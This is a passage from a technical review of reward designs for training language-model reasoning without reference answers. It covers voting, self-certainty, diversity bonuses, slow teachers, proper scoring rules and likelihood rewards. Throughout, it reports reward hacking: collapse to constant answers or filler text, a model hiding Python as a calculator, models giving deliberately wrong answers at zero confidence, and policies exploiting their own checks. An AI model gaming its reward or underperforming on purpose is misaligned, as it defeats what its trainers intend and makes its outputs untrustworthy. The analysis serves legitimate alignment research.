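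Unlike the mutual-information objective, this penalty can rule out swapping all the labels when a problem has two different wrong solutions, because the swap would mark both as correct and create a contradiction. Reversing every label on comparisons such as "A is better than B" creates no contradiction, so there the penalty can't determine which direction is right. Wen and colleagues report results close to those from training on correct labels for checking mathematics and judging truthfulness. Their method failed on an invented personal preference for certain poems, which the model had no basis for predicting.

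### Balanced answers with chance accuracy

Ding tested a diversity term to counter the shared drift. The term is a bonus for the entropy of the average answer in each batch. Ding added only this half of the objective because voting already makes the model more certain on each problem. In theory, a weight of 0.5 on the bonus is always enough to stop the shared drift from growing.

In the simulations, a diversity term with a weight of 0.5 or more prevented collapse in every run, at sizes up to 8,192 problems. Accuracy stayed at about 78%, the same as in runs where each problem simply sharpened. A weight of 0.25 prevented collapse with 512 problems but not with 8,192.

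A large enough bonus stopped the Transformer from giving one constant answer, but it did not preserve accuracy. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs collapsed to one answer. With a weight of 0.25, two of eight collapsed, and with 0.5 or more, none of 24 did. The network then gave balanced, confident answers that were right only about half the time. These answers followed a rule, but no simple feature of the digits matched it on more than 58% of inputs.

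The bonus failed because the network has more than one shared direction. A change in the weights can push half of the inputs toward + and the other half toward −, according to some property unrelated to the sums. The average answer stays balanced, so the bonus doesn't oppose this change. Before voting began, Ding measured the strength of these directions. The one that moved all answers the same way had a strength of about 14,500, and the next three measured 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300. A typical problem's effect on itself was only 94. Once the bonus held back the strongest direction, another could grow.

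Ding concludes that a complete remedy would have to suppress every shared direction that isn't aligned with the model's current answers. Training would then mostly raise the probability of those answers. This might protect the model's initial accuracy, but it would also block some of the changes that could correct a wrong answer.

### Variety in the text

Other diversity terms reward variety inside a response or among responses to the same problem. The simplest is a token-entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the average next-token entropy to the objective. If the main reward is negative token entropy with weight 1, a bonus with weight 0.2 reduces that weight to 0.8, so training still favours the same outputs, but less strongly.

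With a majority vote, the bonus and the reward depend on different things, and noise can satisfy both. Compare two policies under a vote plus 0.01 times the average entropy in nats:

| Policy | Average vote reward | Entropy per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts each problem, with 70% agreement | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.705 |
| Writes random words, then always answers 1 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 1.050 |

The bonus increases the degenerate policy's advantage. Raising the bonus's weight to 0.1 makes the totals 0.75 and 1.50. After it collapsed, Shafayat and colleagues' model behaved much like the second policy. A token-entropy bonus might still help early in training by keeping alternative answers among the samples, but it can't rule out this kind of collapse.

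A novelty reward compares whole responses instead of token probabilities. EVOL-RL (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the majority vote but gives more credit to responses whose reasoning differs from that of the others. This can preserve several ways of reaching the same answer, and the researchers report better results than with voting alone, both on single attempts and on the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. However, rewarding novelty doesn't correct a wrong majority answer. If a program measures novelty as distance between texts, an irrelevant digression can also score as high as a different proof.

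### Votes from another phrasing or an older model

Co-rewarding changes where the votes come from. In its first version, another model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The majority answer to the original question then serves as the label for responses to the rephrased one, and vice versa. If a model relies on accidental features of the wording, its answers to the two versions should match less often. Rephrasing doesn't catch a model that answers 0 to every question, because its answers match however the question is worded.

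The second version takes votes from a *teacher*, a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly updated average of the model's past weights. The third uses both the teacher and the rephrased questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
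| None (before training) | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Slow teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Both | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |
| Reference answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |

The slow teacher accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary voting. Training with it gave better results than training with reference answers on GSM8K, but worse results on the other three tests. The GSM8K gains probably come largely from better formatting, because the untrained model solved only 26% of those grade-school problems but 71% of much harder ones.

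Rephrasing alone kept training stable on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset, but the model still collapsed on the DAPO problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions can be rephrased in more varied ways. Exchanging labels between the original and rephrased questions added little in an ablation on MATH. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2% on MATH-500 with the exchange, and 80.2% when it trained on both sets together but each set used its own votes.

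The teacher stayed stable on both datasets. Its labels became more accurate during training, while the accuracy of ordinary votes rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. A teacher that never changed avoided this fall, but its labels didn't improve, and the final results were worse.

A slow teacher still learns from the model it supervises, so it delays the feedback without removing it. The length of the delay depends on the schedule. Under the published formula, the starting model would still make up about 23% of the teacher's weights after 300 updates, and the teacher would have almost stopped changing. Its labels would then be nearly fixed, like the votes from the starting model that made training more stable for Shafayat and colleagues. The training curves end at about 300 updates, but that group's most stable voting run lasted around 1,000 steps before it collapsed, so longer runs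 would be needed to establish whether the teacher prevents the collapse or only postpones it.

### Comparing whole profiles of certainty

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept self-certainty as a confidence reward but changed how it counts. When they tested the original Intuitor reward, the average self-certainty of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while its validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero.

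Researchers suspected that when self-certainty is averaged over a response, a few extremely certain stretches can outweigh uncertainty elsewhere. To test this, they ranked the tokens of each response by self-certainty and rewarded only one part of the ranking at a time. Rewarding the most certain 10% of tokens brought quick gains and then a steep decline, while rewarding the least certain 10% kept more of the early gains.

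Their method, SIF, uses the whole ranking:

- It sorts each response's tokens by self-certainty and averages them in ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least.
- A response beats another response to the same prompt if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
- It earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it doesn't.
- Responses that are too short for the windows take no part, and the update skips any prompt on which all the rewards are equal.

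The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. SIF's results come from its last checkpoint, and the other methods' results come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

| Model | Before | Intuitor | Majority vote | SIF | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |
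| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |

SIF improved on Intuitor for all three models, even though the choice of checkpoint favoured Intuitor. Its lead over reference answers on the two Qwen models is harder to interpret, because self-certainty contains no information about correctness that the reference answers lack. The extra gain probably comes from something else, such as a preference for longer or better-formatted responses.

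Lu and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain responses in each group raised peak accuracy to 75.9%, but accuracy fell to 6.1% by the end. Discarding 40% of responses at random while keeping Intuitor's reward left a final accuracy of 15.1%. Applying only SIF's minimum length (550 tokens in that comparison) raised final accuracy from 62.7% to 65.2%, while the full method reached 72.7%. Comparing profiles therefore seems to contribute something that a binary reward, random filtering and a length limit don't.

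None of these rules uses the correct answer, so a repetitive response could still score well. If a response opened with uncertain tokens and then repeated itself predictably at length, the uncertain tokens might affect only the lowest window, and the response could win the other nine. Repetition did increase in the reported runs, though more slowly than under Intuitor. Between the best checkpoint and the last, the most frequent word's average share of a response rose from 9.4% to 10.1% with SIF and from 9.1% to 11.5% with Intuitor.

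## Tying the reward to the task

Confidence, agreement and variety can all be high when every answer is wrong. Rewarding correct answers specifically requires information from outside the model, such as a reference answer, a passage of real text or the output of a program. Researchers have combined such information with the model's own probabilities in several ways, and some of these combinations also have loopholes.

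### Adding a confidence bonus to a correctness reward

The simplest combination keeps the verifiable reward and adds a weighted score:

R(y) = correct(y) + w × s(y)

Here correct(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s(y) is a confidence or sequence-shape score, and w is its weight. The extra term can rank two correct responses, or two wrong ones, which correctness alone can't do.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Know When to Explore*, use a weight whose sign depends on the problem. Their method, DACE, samples 16 responses. If more than 60% are right, it adds up to 0.05 for certainty. If fewer are right, it subtracts up to 0.05 instead, to encourage the model to try less obvious approaches. (The printed formula for certainty has the wrong sign, but the training curves fit the description.)

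With Qwen2.5-7B, DACE scored 17.5% on the 2024 AIME and 17.2% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 14.6% and 15.9% for GRPO on correctness alone. Scores on two easier tests differed by half a point or less. An ablation suggests that rewarding certainty contributed little. Averaged over the four tests, correctness alone scored 45.9%, always rewarding certainty scored 45.4%, and always penalising it scored 46.7%, with responses about three times as long. The default version of DACE scored 46.9%. Some of these differences may be noise, because they are small and the scores varied irregularly as the threshold changed.

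Correctness checks did not stop the model from exploiting the reward. In early experiments it hacked the certainty term, so Li and colleagues rescaled certainty to run from 0 to 1 within each group. The model also began to put Python snippets in its solutions and use them as a hidden calculator. The researchers classed this as hacking the answer checker and gave zero reward to any solution containing executable code. That label is debatable because the answers still had to be right, but checking only the final answer doesn't show whether the model used the kind of reasoning that training was meant to teach.

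### Why a small weight may not make a bonus small

A reward with a weight of 0.05 can still matter next to a correctness reward of 1, because GRPO's division by the group standard deviation can cancel the weight. The calculation below is this report's own and does not come from these papers.

Suppose all four rollouts in a group are wrong, with structural scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards are w times those scores, so the mean is 0.5w and the standard deviation is 0.224w:

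A = (w × s − 0.5w) / 0.224w = (s − 0.5) / 0.224

The weight has disappeared. It does make a difference if the group contains both right and wrong answers:

| Group | Structural scores | Advantages at w = 1 | Advantages at w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wrong | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Two wrong, then two right | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | −1.37, −0.34, 0.34, 1.37 | −1.01, −0.99, 0.99, 1.01 |

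Many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which would weaken the effect only at very small weights.

All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight contain no right answer. Those groups would have no effect on training if the reward were correctness alone, but with the bonus they train the model at full strength on a purely intrinsic reward. If DACE uses the standard division, its bonus of at most 0.05 gives the least certain response in an all-wrong group a large positive advantage. That might be useful exploration, but its effect on training is much larger than the bonus's weight implies.

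Researchers can avoid this by paying the bonus only for correct answers, as most sequence-shape methods do:

R(y) = correct(y) × (1 + w × s(y))

When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are now zero, and so are the advantages. Jiang and colleagues made their entropy-drop bonus conditional on a correct answer so that a model couldn't earn it with a plausible but wrong solution.

When every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation still cancels the weight on the structural score. GRPO subtracts the mean, which removes the shared reward of 1, and structural scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 again give advantages from −1.34 to 1.34. The structural score therefore determines most of what the model learns from problems it nearly always solves.

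This is less dangerous than the all-wrong case, because the correctness reward counteracts the bonus when the bonus starts to cause errors. If one rollout in eight is wrong and the bonus's weight is small, that rollout gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others about +0.38 each. But the correctness reward only covers what the checker measures, so a model can still repeat itself or add padding if its final answer stays right. A large enough bonus can also reduce accuracy by favouring a few unusual correct responses, as InfoDensity's strongest length penalty did.

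Two conditional bonuses can also interfere with each other. When Jiang and colleagues used their entropy and length bonuses together from the start, average accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 68.4% when they introduced the bonuses in two phases. The lower figure was also below that of training on correctness alone. Before training, the gradients of the two rewards partly opposed each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.45. After the first phase, it was −0.05, so little conflict remained.

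Without the division, the weight again controls how much the bonus counts. At w = 0.01, the largest advantage in the all-wrong group would be 0.003, compared with about 0.5 for a right answer in the mixed group. Training could also skip every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, but it would then ignore the bonus in those groups.

### Making confidence costly when the answer is wrong

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, use correctness to set the sign of a confidence reward, which they add to an ordinary reward for the outcome:

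- If the answer is right, the model earns α × e^(−H).
- If the answer is wrong, it loses β × e^(−H).

H is the highest entropy at any number the model calculated, ignoring numbers copied from the question. The reward is therefore highest for a confident right answer and lowest for a confident wrong one. The full method averaged 90.7% across four models and two arithmetic tests, compared with 88.6% for ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. But the method also changed the fine-tuning stage, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the reward contributed.

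Wang and Zhang call the reward confidence-calibrated, but its formula doesn't favour calibrated confidence. If an answer is right with probability p, the average bonus is

e^(−H) × (αp − β(1 − p))

With α = β, the bracket is positive when the model has a 60% chance of being right, so the model gets the highest reward by being completely certain. At 40%, the bracket is negative, and the model gets the highest reward by being as uncertain as possible. The reward therefore separates likely successes from likely failures, but it doesn't train the model to be 60% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time.

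### Proper scoring rules for stated confidence

A *proper scoring rule* gives the highest expected reward for reporting the true probability. To use one, researchers ask the model to write a confidence c between 0 and 1 next to its answer. Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined correctness with the Brier score, the squared gap between c and the outcome, in a method known as RLCR:

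R = correct − (c − correct)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when the model reports c = p. At p = 0.6, the model earns an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 0.6, but 0.20 if it claims certainty. When it reports honestly, its average reward is p², so it also gains by being right more often.

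Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards have both properties. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The model gains nothing by misreporting its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose if

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0

for every c, and if f is at least as large as g when c approaches zero. For RLCR, both ratios equal −2. If the ratios are negative everywhere, honest confidence is the only best choice. A plain correctness reward makes both ratios zero, so it passes the weak form of the test but gives the model no reason to be honest.

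This condition is easier to understand as an exam. Kalai and colleagues, whose idea Tan and colleagues build on, imagine an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only for someone more than 75% likely to be right. Stating a confidence c is like agreeing to answer every such exam with t below c. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from fixed offsets, their non-hackable rewards are exactly the weighted combinations of these exams' scores.

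### When deliberate errors pay

The weights matter because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Under RLCR this earns 0, less than an honest attempt with any chance of success. If the Brier score counts double, an honest attempt earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

The expected reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever p, the model's chance of success, is below 0.5. If the model would get a question right 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, so a deliberate error earns more reward. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, a deliberate error earns more whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

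Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. One dataset was HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, with two passages removed at random. Another was DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
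| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

On HotpotQA, the relative losses were largest on the hard questions, where the theory predicts the strongest incentive to fail. By the end of some runs, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Without any correctness reward, both scoring rules drove accuracy to near zero on every dataset. But models don't always learn to exploit a loophole. The double Brier score barely reduced accuracy on BigMath, a third dataset, where accuracy on hard problems was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% for correctness alone.

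Closing the loophole doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One reward in the study gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It satisfies all the conditions, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1%, possibly because the reward rises little when a model with low accuracy improves. Going from a 10% to a 20% chance of success raises the honest reward by about 0.016, compared with 0.03 under RLCR and 0.10 under correctness alone.

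Proper scoring is the most direct remedy for the over-confidence that correctness rewards and intrinsic rewards can both produce. On BigMath, the model trained on correctness alone was the most over-confident, while the RLCR reward produced confidence close to accuracy. Tan and colleagues ran these experiments without dividing by the group standard deviation. But proper scoring applies only to the confidence number the model writes, so its token probabilities could remain far too concentrated. It also requires real correctness labels, because scoring confidence against a majority vote would teach a model to predict how often its own answers agree.

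### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

A reference answer can also go directly into a probability reward. The model writes its reasoning z, and the training code then computes how probable the reference answer a* is as the next piece of text:

R = π(a* | x, z) or R = log π(a* | x, z)

This reward uses the same arithmetic as a confidence reward, but it measures the probability of text from the dataset. Confidence in a wrong answer lowers the reward because it leaves less probability for the right one. The probability version equals the chance that a sampled answer matches the reference exactly. It therefore has the same average as an exact-match check, but it is less noisy and doesn't require sampling an answer.

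*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. On mathematics problems with short answers, these rewards did about as well as the usual right-or-wrong reward, or slightly better. On long answers such as proofs, the probability reward failed because the probability of an exact match was too small.

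Suppose a reference proof has 200 tokens. Under one chain of reasoning, the model gives each token a probability of 0.80, and under a better one, 0.82. The whole proof then has a probability of about 4 × 10^−20 under the first chain and 6 × 10^−18 under the second. The difference is too small to train on without rescaling, such as dividing by the standard deviation, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not do. The log-probabilities are −44.6 and −39.7, a difference of about 5.

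The log-probability reward was the only one that worked in every setting, but on long answers it did no better than supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers without reasoning. It also shortened the reasoning, which later recovered its length on short-answer mathematics but stayed very short on long answers. Length bonuses and KL penalties preserved the reasoning but reduced performance.

Part of the explanation may be that the gradient has two terms:

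log π(a* | x, z) × ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a* | x, z)

The first reinforces useful reasoning. The second trains the model directly on the reference answer, so the model can improve with hardly any reasoning. The logarithm may also make reasoning risky. If one chain gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the average log-probability is as low as if both had given it 0.03. Skipping the reasoning avoids that penalty. Neither explanation is established, but a model that stops reasoning can score well without learning what the reward was meant to teach.

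### Using ordinary text as the reference

Ordinary documents supply a reference for free, because each token has a known successor. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have a model write a short chain of reasoning c before predicting the next token of a real document. The reward is the *information gain*, the amount by which the reasoning makes the real token more probable:

r(c) = log p(next token | text, c) − log p̄(next token | text)

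The second term comes from a slow teacher, like the one in Co-rewarding, that predicts the token without reasoning. If reasoning raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. If reasoning lowers it to 0.1, the reward is log 0.5, or about −0.69.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues made the baseline lag behind the model partly to limit reward hacking. In the formulas as printed, however, the baseline has no effect on the updates, because all chains written for the same token share one baseline value, which cancels when training subtracts the group's mean reward. The real text ties the reward to the task, since a chain of reasoning gains only if it predicts the actual token better than the other chains do.

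After this training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 36.0% on a set of mathematics and science tests, up from 30.3%. With ordinary pretraining on the same text instead, it averaged 30.9%. After both versions received identical further training, including reinforcement learning with checked answers, the RLP version averaged 42.5% and the other 39.9%.

The gain appears larger for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whose overall score rose from 42.8% to 61.3% with RLP, but this result needs more caution. RLP raised the model's science average from 34.5% to 57.3%, but later training without RLP raised it to 58.9%, so much of the gain was possible without RLP. Combining RLP with the later training raised it to 64.5%. On a second scoring of the same science tests, adding RLP lowered the final result from 66.9% to 64.8%.

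*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model as a judge. The policy reads the start of a sentence and describes what the next word could be, without seeing the real one. The judge, a frozen Llama model, then predicts the word from this description alone. The reward is the probability that the judge gives to the real next word.

Shen and colleagues found that the policy tended to name a few specific words instead of reasoning about the context. The policy had never seen the answer, so it couldn't leak it, but naming its best guesses was a good way to raise the judge's probabilities. This is unsurprising because the reward uses probability without a logarithm, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose three words have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 if the judge reproduces these probabilities, but 0.5 if the description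 leads the judge to put all its probability on the first word.

To counter this, Shen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to 0.1 times the difference between the judge's predictions from the description and its predictions from the original text. The penalty slightly improved average scores on next-word tests, from 75.0% to 75.7% for a Qwen model and from 73.3% to 75.1% for a Llama model. But it also made the descriptions too general. People compared descriptions from four versions of the Qwen model on 150 contexts, with ties allowed. For thorough reasoning, they chose the version with the penalty in 83% of cases and the version without it in 52%. For naming or describing the expected word, they chose the version with the penalty in only 41% of cases and the version without it in 81%.

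### When checking is easier than solving

Some tasks don't need a reference answer because a program can check any proposed solution. In Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. If the numbers are 3, 7 and 25 and the target is 46, one solution is 25 + 3 × 7. Four numbers allow up to 7,680 combinations of order, operators and brackets, but checking a proposed solution takes only one calculation.

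He and colleagues give other examples of this asymmetry. A program can test a proposed integral numerically at sample points, run code against tests, or check a formal proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Unlike a confidence reward, these checks don't become less reliable as the policy changes.

In their own Countdown experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, using the model's verdict on its answer as the reward. The model wrote an expression, then received a second prompt asking it to check the numbers, the operators and the result, and to answer True or False. One sentence in the paper could mean that a scoring program set the reward, but the rest of the experiment rules this out. He and colleagues call the model's verdict the proxy reward used in training, and they list training on the program's score as a separate comparison.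 They also measured how often the reward matched the truth, which would be pointless if the program had supplied it.

This reward is intrinsic in the sense used here because it included no outside check of the answer, although He and colleagues classify it as external. It differs from a confidence reward in that the model applies the rules of the puzzle to a finished expression.

That difference seems to have helped, since both models reached much higher accuracy than with average log-probability as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as the policy began to exploit its own checking. Their reliability then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising. The share of verdicts that matched the truth settled above 50%, so many of the rewards could still have been wrong.

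The result also depended on the model and the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with a strict prompt that told it not to look for a new solution, but not with a simpler list of checks. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just above 60% to over 80%. These runs show that a model can sometimes learn from its own checking on a task where checking is easy, but they don't test a reward independent of the model.

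### What outside information costs

Most of these remedies again require the references, tests or verifiers that intrinsic rewards were meant to avoid. A correctness bonus, a proper scoring rule and a reference-probability reward all need a reference answer for every training problem. If a program checks the answers instead, someone still has to write the tests or state the theorem correctly.

Using real text removes the need for labels but takes more computation, because the model must write several chains of reasoning to learn from one token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied their reward to only one random token per document. Even so, ordinary pretraining could process 35 times as much text with the same computation, though they report that pretraining still did worse. Real text also provides a narrower check than a human grader would, because it shows only which token the writer used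 next, whether or not what the writer said was true.
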